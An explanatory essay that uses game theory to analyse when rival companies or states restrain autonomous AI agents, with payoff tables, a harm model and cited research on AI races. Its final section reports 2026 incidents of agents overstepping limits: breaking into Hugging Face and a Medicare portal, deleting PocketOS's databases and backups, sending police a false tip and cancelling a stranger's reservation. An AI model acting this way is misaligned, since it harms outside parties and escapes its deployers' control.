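# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes restraint on autonomous AI

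## What is being chosen, and what do the three games predict?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Political scientists have long used three of its simplest models, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken, to explain why rivals do or do not refrain from actions that endanger both, especially building arms. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply them to whether a firm or government should let AI systems act on their own or limit them to work that a person checks before it takes effect. The models give different predictions about whether two rivals can hold back, so the prediction for AI depends on which model fits.

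Suppose two companies host websites for other businesses, and each has an AI system that can find a fault in its servers and write the repair. Each company must decide whether the system may install the repair itself or only draft it for an engineer to read and install. If the system only drafts, an engineer reads each repair before it can affect customers' data, but faults can't be fixed faster than the engineers can read. Letting the system install repairs removes that limit, but a wrong repair can then go live on every server with the same fault while nobody is watching. Customers compare the two companies, so what each gains or loses by its decision depends on what the other decides.

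### Tool-like AI, autonomous agents and who decides

Tool-like AI answers questions or carries out bounded steps while a person makes each consequential decision. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each one. These are the ends of a scale, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, divides into five levels named for the user's remaining role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the same levels. In its definitions, an operator directs all of the agent's actions, while a collaborator plans and acts with the agent. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when a specified kind of risk requires approval, and an observer can only monitor.

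The people at a hosting company are operators or collaborators if its AI only drafts repairs, and approvers or observers if the AI installs them. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a separate scale for software engineering, with five levels that track how much authority has passed from people to AI. Both scales descend from a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines.

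The approver level is the hard one to classify. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that asks before consequential actions, under conditions the user may set. If those conditions catch every repair that could do damage, the company is in effect still using a tool, but if they catch only one repair in fifty, it has deployed an agent. Feng and colleagues also list an unsolved problem at this level, which is how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. If an engineer clicks "approve" four hundred times a day, the company has moved toward greater autonomy without changing its policy, and a rival could hardly tell.

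Sources disagree about whether any existing system belongs at the far end of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, repeats a 2025 source's claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had already placed two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at the observer level. Much of this disagreement seems to be about the word "fully", since even an observer keeps activity logs and an emergency off switch. It makes little difference to the games, because the choice in them is whether to give up approval of each step. Users of Devin, a coding agent that Feng and colleagues put at the approver level, can already do that.

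Three kinds of player face the choice. A developer trains AI models and decides whether to offer them as agents. A deployer uses a system in its own business, as the hosting companies do. A state deploys systems in its ministries and armed forces, and writes the rules for developers and deployers on its territory. One organisation can fill several roles, as AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they sell agents and also run them internally. The roles need separating because a developer worries about sales and reputation, a deployer about its customers and servers, and a state about its security.

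Restraint here means keeping to tool-like AI, and defection means deploying autonomous agents. "Defection" is a game theory term and does not imply wrongdoing. A company that deploys agents may not have broken any promise.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

With two players and two choices there are four possible outcomes, and a player's payoff is a number for how good an outcome is to that player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives the names behind the standard letters for these payoffs. R, the reward, is what each player gets when both restrain. T, the temptation, goes to a player that defects while its rival restrains, and the rival gets S, the sucker's payoff. P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect.

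A payoff includes everything the player cares about, so a prisoner's dilemma does not require greed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that players who rationally pursue any goals can end up with less of what they want than if they had not pursued them rationally. Two laboratories that care mainly about safety can face a prisoner's dilemma as easily as two that care about profit, if each trusts itself more than the other to develop AI safely.

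A choice is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking, for each cell of its table, whether either player would gain by switching. Each cell in the tables below lists company A's payoff first and company B's second.

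### The prisoner's dilemma

The order of payoffs is T over R over P over S, here 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Deploying agents is the dominant strategy because it raises a company's payoff whatever its rival does, from 3 to 4 if the rival restrains and from 0 to 1 if the rival deploys. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to deploy. In every other cell, at least one company is holding back and could gain by deploying.

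So the game predicts that both companies will deploy and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. A promise from B to hold back does not help, because A does better by deploying even if it believes the promise. This can happen without any misunderstanding, since each company only has to know its own payoffs. The textbook chapter *Game Theory*, from the AI Safety Book, uses this reasoning to explain how an AI race could continue even though everyone in it agrees that it risks catastrophe. The reasoning covers a single round, and rivals who expect to meet again have more options.

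*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a version with states as players. The defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on drones that find and kill without human confirmation. If both the state and its rival accept, they keep rough parity. If only the minister's side accepts, the rival's swarms outmatch its piloted aircraft, which is the worst result. If only the minister's side accelerates, it gains a decisive edge in the air. If both accelerate, they pay for an arms race and risk misfires, which is worse than mutual limits but better than accepting limits alone. These payoffs exactly match the prisoner's dilemma, but they are not evidence about real ministers, because the researchers had a language model write the scenario to fit the game.

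The game came out of the RAND Corporation, which recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. Early in 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row. They wanted to know whether real players would reach Nash's equilibrium, and suspected that it was a poor guide to what sensible people do. The two colleagues did not settle into constant defection. Nash, who commented on a draft, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from one, so the result did not count against his prediction for a single round. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) later reported six experiments and analyses on how far the theory applied to people actually playing or bargaining.

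The story about prisoners came a little later, when Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis supervisor, wanted one for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. He invented two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed. Rasmusen (2005), an economist who obtained Tucker's handout from him in the 1980s, dates it to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". It is doubtful that Tucker also coined the name "prisoner's dilemma", though many books say he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest printed use is in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

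### The stag hunt

Now suppose that deploying alone is worth less than mutual restraint. R is 3, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A deploys | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies restrain, a company that switched to deploying agents would see its payoff fall from 3 to 2, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If both deploy, a company that went back to drafting only would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0, so mutual deployment is also an equilibrium. Neither mixed cell is an equilibrium, because the restraining company would get 1 instead of 0 by deploying, and the deploying company would get 3 instead of 2 by restraining.

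Neither choice is dominant, so a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B restrains. On average, restraint is then worth 3p to A, and deploying is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is the better choice when 3p exceeds p + 1, which happens when p is above one half. This break-even probability is the trust threshold, and for any stag hunt it equals (P − S) divided by (P − S) + (R − T). If S, the payoff from restraining alone, were −3, the threshold would rise to four fifths, and a company that thought its rival three-quarters likely to restrain would still deploy.

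Restraint therefore holds if both players expect it to and collapses if they do not, even when the payoffs are identical and the players are equally reasonable.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can trap a stag if they all keep to their posts, but if one runs after a passing hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the story to show how states can fail to realise interests they share. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) turned it into a ranking of outcomes for governments, from best to worst: general disarmament, keeping a high level of arms while others disarm, an arms competition with a high risk of war, and being disarmed while others are armed.

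Jervis also asked why a hunter would expect a companion to give up his own first choice. The companion might not understand the situation, might not control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or might suspect that a third hunter is unreliable. Voicing these doubts makes the problem worse, because a hunter who hears that others doubt him has more reason to think they will leave. The same could happen between laboratories if one publicly warns that a competitor is about to release agents. Whether or not the warning is sincere, it lowers everyone's p.

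### Chicken

Chicken swaps the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. T is 4, R is 3, S is 1 and P is 0, so mutual deployment is the worst result. The hosting companies would be playing chicken if two sets of agents working on connected networks did so much damage that a company whose rival had already deployed would rather keep its engineers in charge and lose some customers.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
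|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is unstable here because either company can go from 3 to 4 by deploying. Mutual deployment is also unstable, because either can go from 0 to 1 by restraining. The two outcomes in which one company deploys and the other restrains are stable, since the first would drop from 4 to 3 by stopping and the second would drop from 1 to 0 by deploying. The game therefore predicts one of these two outcomes, but the payoffs don't determine which. Both companies have a reason to fight over who deploys, because the one that does gets 4 and the other gets 1.

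In another equilibrium, each company chooses at random, independently of the other. If B restrains with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q from restraining and 4q from deploying. These are equal when q is one half, and B is likewise indifferent when A restrains half the time. Both companies then restrain in a quarter of cases, exactly one deploys in half, and both deploy and cause the crash in the remaining quarter. Each company's average payoff is 2. If they instead used a single coin toss that both could see to decide which one deploys, they would average 2.5 each and never crash.

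The randomness is more naturally read as each company's uncertainty about what the other will do than as a literal coin toss over deployment policy. With no signal to settle who gives way, both sometimes go ahead. The figure of one quarter is specific to these payoffs. A worse crash makes both sides more careful, but it does not bring the risk to zero. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, has a chicken table with a far worse crash: 0 each for mutual restraint, 1 and −1 when one side defects, and −10 each when both do. With those payoffs, the same calculation has each side restrain nine times in ten, so both defect on average once in a hundred rounds.

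According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, chicken is named after a dare among American teenagers in the 1950s. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to turn aside is the chicken. Cold War strategists saw the same structure in nuclear crises, especially the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because each government wanted the other to back down and both dreaded what would follow if neither did. In 1971 the political scientist Glenn Snyder reviewed such applications of chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Clifton cites his article, along with Jervis's, as a source for the use of these games in international politics.

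### Telling the games apart

Clifton, following Macy and Flache, describes the games by two payoff differences. "Greed" is T − R, the gain from deploying against a restrained rival. "Fear" is P − S, the gain from deploying against a rival that deploys. Their signs and the ranking of R and P distinguish the three games from each other and from two simpler ones.

| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Mutual outcomes | Equilibria without chance |
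|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | positive | positive | R over P | both deploy |
| Stag hunt | negative | positive | R over P | both restrain; both deploy |
| Chicken | positive | negative | R over P | one deploys, the other restrains |
| Harmony | negative | negative | R over P | both restrain |
| Deadlock | positive | positive | P over R | both deploy |

Neither side needs an agreement in a harmony game, because restraint is best whatever the rival does. In deadlock, each side does best by defecting whatever the rival does, and both prefer mutual defection to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to agree on.

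Theorists pay little attention to either of these games, and the political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), thought that this misled people. He took up a warning from his colleague Harrison Wagner that analysts use the three famous games too readily. They should first check whether parties in conflict had any common interest, and whether parties who cooperated had anything to gain by defecting. The warning applies to AI. If both hosting companies let their agents install repairs, an outsider could be looking at a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt in which trust failed, a deadlock in which both companies are glad to have agents, or a game of chicken in which neither gave way. The remedies differ. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it does nothing unless something else changes the payoffs. In a deadlock, the two companies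 have no problem between them to remedy, though outsiders may suffer.

Rivals may also rank the outcomes differently from each other. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the stag hunt. B would prefer to restrain if A did, but deploying is dominant for A. If B knows A's payoffs, it expects A to deploy and deploys too, getting 1 instead of 0. Both end with 1, as they would if both had the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint therefore fails if even one player prefers to deploy alone, however sincere the other is.

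The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, with many firms in the market, a firm in a stag hunt does better to show restraint once enough others do, while a firm in chicken does better to show restraint only as long as few others do.

It is hard to tell from a description alone which game applies, as work by Cobben and colleagues shows. They had a language model go through 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI, and name every standard two-player game that could plausibly fit. The model found 604 entries that involved several strategic actors and matched each to three games on average. Asking for every plausible game raises that average. As shorthand, the researchers associate the prisoner's dilemma with races for capability, chicken with brinkmanship, and the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices. A decision to deploy autonomous agents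 has elements of all three.

Real decision-makers sometimes write their rankings down. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission he described as "strongly biasing the analysis". In the letters used here, the army had ranked T over P over S and left out R. Whether it placed R above or below T would have shown whether the game was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

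## What decides which game is being played?

In 1903, the army officers ranked the railway outcomes by weighing a line's defensive advantage against its cost. Anyone who can estimate components like these separately can calculate the order of the payoffs, which determines the game, instead of guessing it from a description.

Recognising a game is fairly easy once the players' ranking of the outcomes is spelled out. Two people sorted 30 of the scenarios from Cobben and colleagues into six games without seeing the payoff tables, and they agreed on 26. But a language model had written a ranking into each scenario. With real AI agents, people disagree about the ranking itself, so it helps to know which facts produce it.

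The formula below is an illustration made for this text. No published model seems to describe the choice between tool-like AI and autonomous agents in quite this way, but the formula's parts have precedents, and several models of AI races give similar results.

### The parts of each payoff

Payoffs for the two hosting companies are in millions of dollars a year, measured as changes from a starting point where both have engineers install every repair. R is the payoff at that starting point, so it is 0.

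Suppose A alone lets its agents install repairs. It fixes faults faster, takes customers from B and spends less on engineers. Together these benefits are its lone gain, G. Its agents' mistakes also lead to lost data, refunds and departing customers. These losses are its borne harm, h, so T = G − h.

B loses customers to A, and this left-behind loss is L. A's agents may also damage B directly, for instance by flooding a network both companies use, and B can't prevent this by keeping its own engineers in charge. This imposed harm is k, so S = −L − k.

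If both companies deploy, neither gets ahead, but each still saves on engineers. This joint gain, J, is usually smaller than G. Each company suffers harm from its own agents and its rival's, so P = J − h − k.

The harms are expected values, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 500 million in a year counts as 5 million. The formula also assumes that both companies face the same numbers and that harms add up, so that B's agents do the same damage to A whether or not A has agents of its own.

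Computer security researchers have long divided risk in a similar way. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) builds on a model in which a player faces both direct contamination and risk transferred from other players. Investing in security protects the player completely from direct contamination, but the transferred risk depends on what the others do. Restraint works like that investment, because it protects A from damage by its own agents but not by B's.

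### Three tests

Comparing the payoffs in pairs gives three tests.

- A company deploys alone if T is greater than R, which means that G exceeds h.
- It deploys in reply to its rival if P is greater than S. Since k lowers both payoffs equally, it cancels out, and the condition is that J + L exceeds h.
- Both companies are better off with mutual restraint if R is greater than P, which means that h + k exceeds J.

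A company that follows its rival gets the joint gain J and stops losing customers, which is worth L, so it gains J + L before subtracting the harm h. G − h is therefore what the previous section called greed, and J + L − h is what it called fear.

Clifton also requires that mutual restraint in a social dilemma beat taking turns at deploying alone. In these terms, h + k + L must exceed G. If a lone deployer gains so much that this fails, the two companies could do better by letting one deploy and sharing the proceeds. All five examples in the next table meet the condition.

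### Why harm to the rival does not deter

Borne harm appears in both of the tests that determine whether a company deploys, so enough of it will stop a company from deploying. Imposed harm appears in neither test and affects only how bad mutual deployment is compared with mutual restraint.

Suppose G is 4, L is 5, J is 1, h is 1 and k is 3. Deploying then raises a company's payoff by 3 if its rival restrains and by 5 if its rival deploys. If the agents were ten times as dangerous to the other company, k would be 30. The payoff from mutual deployment would fall from −3 to −30, and the payoff from restraining alone would fall from −8 to −35. Deploying would still raise a company's payoff by 3 or 5, because a company can't reduce the danger from its rival's agents by giving up its own.

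Imposed harm makes an agreement more valuable. Moving from mutual deployment to mutual restraint was worth 3 to each company and is now worth 30, so each should be willing to pay far more for inspections or a binding contract. In a single round, imposed harm therefore gives each company a reason to negotiate, but not to hold back alone.

The result qualifies the findings of *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which examines when competing AI companies would keep up their spending on safety. Using a payoff table with a separate variable for each outcome, the paper identifies five factors that favour cooperation: confidence that the other company will cooperate, a high payoff from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting the other, and a large shared loss if both defect. Each factor raises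 the incentive to cooperate if the other payoffs stay the same. But imposed harm lowers S, the payoff from cooperating alone, by as much as it lowers P, the payoff when both defect. A large shared loss therefore encourages restraint only to the extent that a company can avoid the loss by restraining itself.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), perhaps the closest published model of a firm's choice, has a similar split between the harm a firm bears and the harm it imposes on others. Each firm decides how much of its work to automate. Automation saves that firm money but reduces demand across the whole market, and all firms share the loss equally. If switching to automation costs nothing, a firm automates everything when the saving exceeds its own share of the loss.

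Suppose that automating a piece of work saves a firm 1 and costs the market 3, split equally among the firms. With two firms, each would bear 1.5 of the loss it caused, so neither automates. With four, each bears only 0.75 because more of the loss falls on rivals, so all four automate. Every firm then saves 1 but loses 3, because it also bears a share of the losses the other three cause. The harm in that model is lost demand, which occurs even if the agents make no mistakes.

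### From deadlock to harmony

The table applies the formula to five sets of numbers. In the first four rows, only the harms change.

| G | L | J | h | k | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.5 | −5.3 | 0.2 | Deadlock |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −8 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −8 | −7 | Stag hunt |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −8 | −9 | Harmony |
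| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −6 | Chicken |

When the agents are almost harmless, both companies deploy and each ends up 0.2 better off than under mutual restraint. When h is 1 and k is 3, both still deploy but each ends up 3 worse off than under mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

At a borne harm of 5, a company no longer wants to deploy alone, because its agents would do it more harm than the 4 it would gain. It would still deploy if its rival did, since following is worth 6 before harm. This makes the game a stag hunt, with a trust threshold of one half. For any stag hunt with these parts, the threshold is (J + L − h) divided by (J + L − G). In this example, it falls to one quarter if h is 5.5 and rises to three quarters if h is 4.5, so a modest error in estimating how much damage agents do to their owner can change whether a company holds back. Imposed harm doesn't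 affect the threshold.

When the harm a company bears from the agents is 7, it exceeds even what the company could gain by catching up. Each company then restrains its agents, whatever its rival does.

The last row gives chicken because the competitive terms change, with being first worth 6 and following a rival worth only 3. The harm a company bears from deploying is 4, which lies between the two, so the company deploys if its rival holds back and holds back if its rival deploys.

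In general, a stag hunt requires a borne harm above G, the value of going first, and below J + L, the value of following a rival. Chicken requires a borne harm above J + L and below G, so the same competitive terms can't produce both games. If following is worth more than going first, rising borne harm turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into harmony. If going first is worth more, the intermediate game is chicken. Which of the two games can arise in a real market therefore depends on whether agents are mainly useful for getting ahead or mainly needed to avoid falling behind.

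Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found the same sequence from deadlock to safe play in a different model. Two players choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round of a race that lasts nine rounds on average. An Unsafe round moves a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brings a larger immediate payoff. But a player that wins or ties may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that rises with its share of Unsafe rounds up to a fixed maximum. This risk falls only on that player.

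When players choose one course and keep to it, two Safe players earn 59 each on average. Before accounting for the risk of a setback, two Unsafe players earn 68 each, and a lone Unsafe player earns 121.6 while its Safe rival earns 5.4. If the maximum chance of a setback is below about 13 per cent, each player does best by being Unsafe, and both earn more than if both were Safe. Between 13 and 51.5 per cent, each still does best by being Unsafe, but both would earn more if both were Safe. Between 51.5 and about 92 per cent, both Safe and both Unsafe are equilibria. Above 92 per cent, both Safe is the only equilibrium.

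The stag hunt in that model comes from the risk of a setback. Without that risk, switching from Safe to Unsafe gains a player 62.6 whatever its rival does, so the competitive terms alone favour neither a stag hunt nor chicken. But a player that breaks away stands to lose 121.6 in a setback, while one that ties with an Unsafe rival stands to lose only 68. It therefore takes less risk to deter a player from going Unsafe when its rival is Safe. Similarly, a hosting company whose agents win it a large share of the market could have more to lose, because a single bad repair would then reach more customers.

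*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), classifies the contest between states in this way. It models two states that each either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause. For each state, it calculates how harmful a loss of control must be before the state will pause if its rival pauses, and how harmful it must be before the state will pause even if its rival races. These thresholds correspond to the points where borne harm exceeds G and where it exceeds J + L. They divide the possibilities into four "worlds", named Safe Harmony, Trust, Preemption and Subversion.

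Trust is the stag hunt. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. Roussel and colleagues note that this world includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it. A deadlock has the same single equilibrium, so counting equilibria can't show whether the two states share any interest in a pause. That also requires comparing h + k with J.

In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races. The formula gives this result if the players' numbers differ. Suppose the competitive terms are the same as in the first four rows, with k at 3, but A would bear a harm of 7 from its own agents and B only 1. A then restrains whatever B does, and B deploys whatever A does, so B gets 3 and A gets −8. Restraint is still A's better choice, because it would get −9 if it deployed too.

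*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the narrower claim that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In this report's terms, that is true only if the expected harm to the winner exceeds the prize for winning alone. A government that thinks the harm is smaller than the prize would therefore not see the race as a stag hunt.

### When harms do not add up

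So far we have assumed that each set of agents does its own damage, regardless of the other. Researchers who study shared computer networks do not take this for granted. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) lists three older models, which it credits to the economist Hal Varian, of how one user's security depends on everyone's effort. Security depends on every user's effort in the total-effort model, on the least careful user in the weakest-link model, and on the most careful user in the best-shot model. If restraint is the effort, each model has a counterpart in the choice about agents.

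Damage can depend on the weakest link. The first company to deploy agents might cause a scandal that makes customers stop trusting any host with their data. Both companies then suffer the full damage, d, and a second deployment adds nothing. The payoffs become T = G − d, S = −L − d and P = J − d.

A company whose rival has deployed now suffers d whether or not it deploys too. Joining leaves it better off by J + L, so it always joins. This rules out chicken and harmony, because in both games a company prefers to hold back once its rival has deployed. With G at 4, L at 5, J at 1 and d at 7, T is −3, S is −12 and P is −6, so the game is a stag hunt. When harms added up, a borne harm of 7 produced harmony.

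The trust threshold in this example is two thirds. If d were 50, it would fall to about 12 per cent, so a company would restrain even with very little confidence that its rival would do the same. Mutual deployment would still be an equilibrium, because a company that is sure its rival will cause the disaster has no reason to hold back, however great the disaster is.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that compete to advance a technology whose most advanced version exposes everyone to a common disaster. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that a player's best reply in weakest-link games in general is to match the lowest effort among the others. A hosting company that is more careful than the least careful one gets no additional safety for its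 extra effort.

Suppose instead that damage comes only when both companies deploy. One company's agents might work well alone, but two sets might undo each other's repairs on connected servers until both networks fail. A lone deployer then bears no harm and always gains G. If G is 4, L is 2, J is 1 and each company suffers a harm of 6 when both deploy, then R is 0, T is 4, S is −2 and P is −5. This is chicken, though if the companies took turns deploying alone, each would average 1, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint.

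A company loses 2 if it holds back alone and 5 if it deploys too, so it is better off letting its rival have the market. This is true only if the joint damage exceeds J + L, which is 3 here. If the damage were only 2, P would be −1, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt can't arise, because nothing deters a company from deploying alone.

Here one company's restraint is enough to protect both, as in the best-shot model. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses such a game, in which two players each choose how reliable to make their own safeguard, and the system is safe if either safeguard works. When protection is valuable enough relative to its cost, there are equilibria in which one player provides all of it and the other provides none. There is also an equilibrium in which both provide some. If the value of protection is twice the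 paper's cost parameter, each player makes its safeguard two-thirds reliable, and both safeguards fail one time in nine. This shared equilibrium resembles the one in chicken in which each driver sometimes goes straight.

The table assumes that G, L and J are all positive.

| When the damage occurs | A company deploys alone if | It deploys in reply if | Possible games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployment adds its own (h to the deployer) | G exceeds h | J + L exceeds h | All five |
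| The first deployment does all of it (d to each) | G exceeds d | Always | Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt |
| Only when both deploy (m to each) | Always | J + L exceeds m | Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma, chicken |

Many real harms would fall between these cases. Ruin is one, because a company can be ruined only once. Suppose that each deployment has an even chance, independent of the other, of ruining both companies, and that ruin is a harm of 14 to each. With G at 4, L at 5 and J at 1, a single deployment has an expected harm of 7 to each company, so T is −3 and S is −12. Two deployments raise the chance of ruin only to three quarters, because in some cases both sets of agents would have caused it. The expected harm is then 10.5, so P is −9.5. That is better than −12, so a company whose rival has deployed will deploy too, and the game is a stag hunt. If the harms had added up to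 14, P would have been −13 and the game would have been harmony.

If harms add up, danger from a rival's agents doesn't affect a company's own choice, as in the earlier result about imposed harm. But when the danger is ruin, the rival's threat makes restraint less attractive, because the company has less left to protect.

### Harm to people outside the game

The formula covers only the two companies. Faulty repairs could expose patients' records at a hospital whose website one of the companies hosts, and those patients don't choose either company's policy. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer. This outside harm, w, may be many times larger than h and k, but it enters none of the three tests because neither company suffers it.

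In the deadlock in the first row of the table of examples, each company gains 0.2 when both deploy, or 0.4 together. If each company's agents also do harm worth 2 to the public, the public loses 4 in total, yet both companies would oppose an agreement to restrain. Deadlock is therefore worse for the public than a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players share the public's interest in mutual restraint.

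*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), shows the harm to outsiders by adding humanity's ranking of each outcome to a prisoner's dilemma. Humanity ranks mutual restraint best and mutual defection worst, while each player ranks them second best and second worst. The post adds that the game would move towards a stag hunt if a racer came to expect to lose control of what it built. The racer would not need to care about humanity for this to happen, because it would be harmed too.

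Law can have a similar effect, without making the agents any safer, by making a deployer pay for the harm they do to outsiders. Suppose the hosting companies are in the prisoner's dilemma of the second row, with a borne harm of 1, and each company's agents also do harm worth 8 to outsiders. If courts make the deployer pay for half of this outside harm, its borne harm rises to 5 and the game becomes a stag hunt. If they make it pay for all of it, its borne harm rises to 9 and both companies restrain their agents without any agreement.

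Outsiders may also gain from competition, so restraint that is good for the players may be bad for the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but mostly good for their customers. If agents repair faults faster and seldom do damage, w could be negative, and two hosting companies that agreed to keep agents out might be protecting their profits at their customers' expense.

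A company may care about outsiders even if no court makes it pay for harming them. It then counts harm from its own agents as part of h and harm from its rival's agents as part of k. If each deployment adds to the harm, caring makes the company more likely to hold back. But if the first deployment does all the damage, even a company that cares deeply about the public will deploy once its rival has, because holding back would no longer prevent any harm.

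## How much of the harm from autonomous agents falls on their deployers?

In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that nobody had attacked the company. Because PocketOS both deployed the agent and lost the data, all of the harm fell on the deployer.

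In the year's most widely reported incidents, agents got into other people's systems. Such harm deters a deployer only if the deployer bears some of the cost, through repair bills, lost business, lawsuits, fines or insurance premiums.

### Who was hurt in 2026

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. Hugging Face does not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable models, so most of the harm fell on a company outside that race. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had neither the time nor the resources for a legal fight. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing,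 according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report.

A month earlier, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and taken data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to emails tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, in a message to an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an inquiry that the breach might have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent that message, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled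 over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. His government still set up a taskforce, ordered a review and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australian taxpayers paid for that work. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences.

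According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* names Meta as another developer whose agents attacked outside companies, and notes that none of these incidents caused reported damage. The incidents are therefore better evidence of who bears the losses from an agent's mistakes than of how large those losses could be.

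Some harms were small and odd. An Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* mentions an AI system that cancelled a stranger's reservation so that its user could jump a waiting list. The user benefited, and the only person harmed had no dealings with the system.

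### Costs that arrive without a lawsuit

The conduct of its agents has cost OpenAI money. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over 500,000 dollars a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. A year of searching at that rate would cost more than 180 million dollars. Kwon also said that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to make its models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". OpenAI can't use that computing power to serve customers or train new products.

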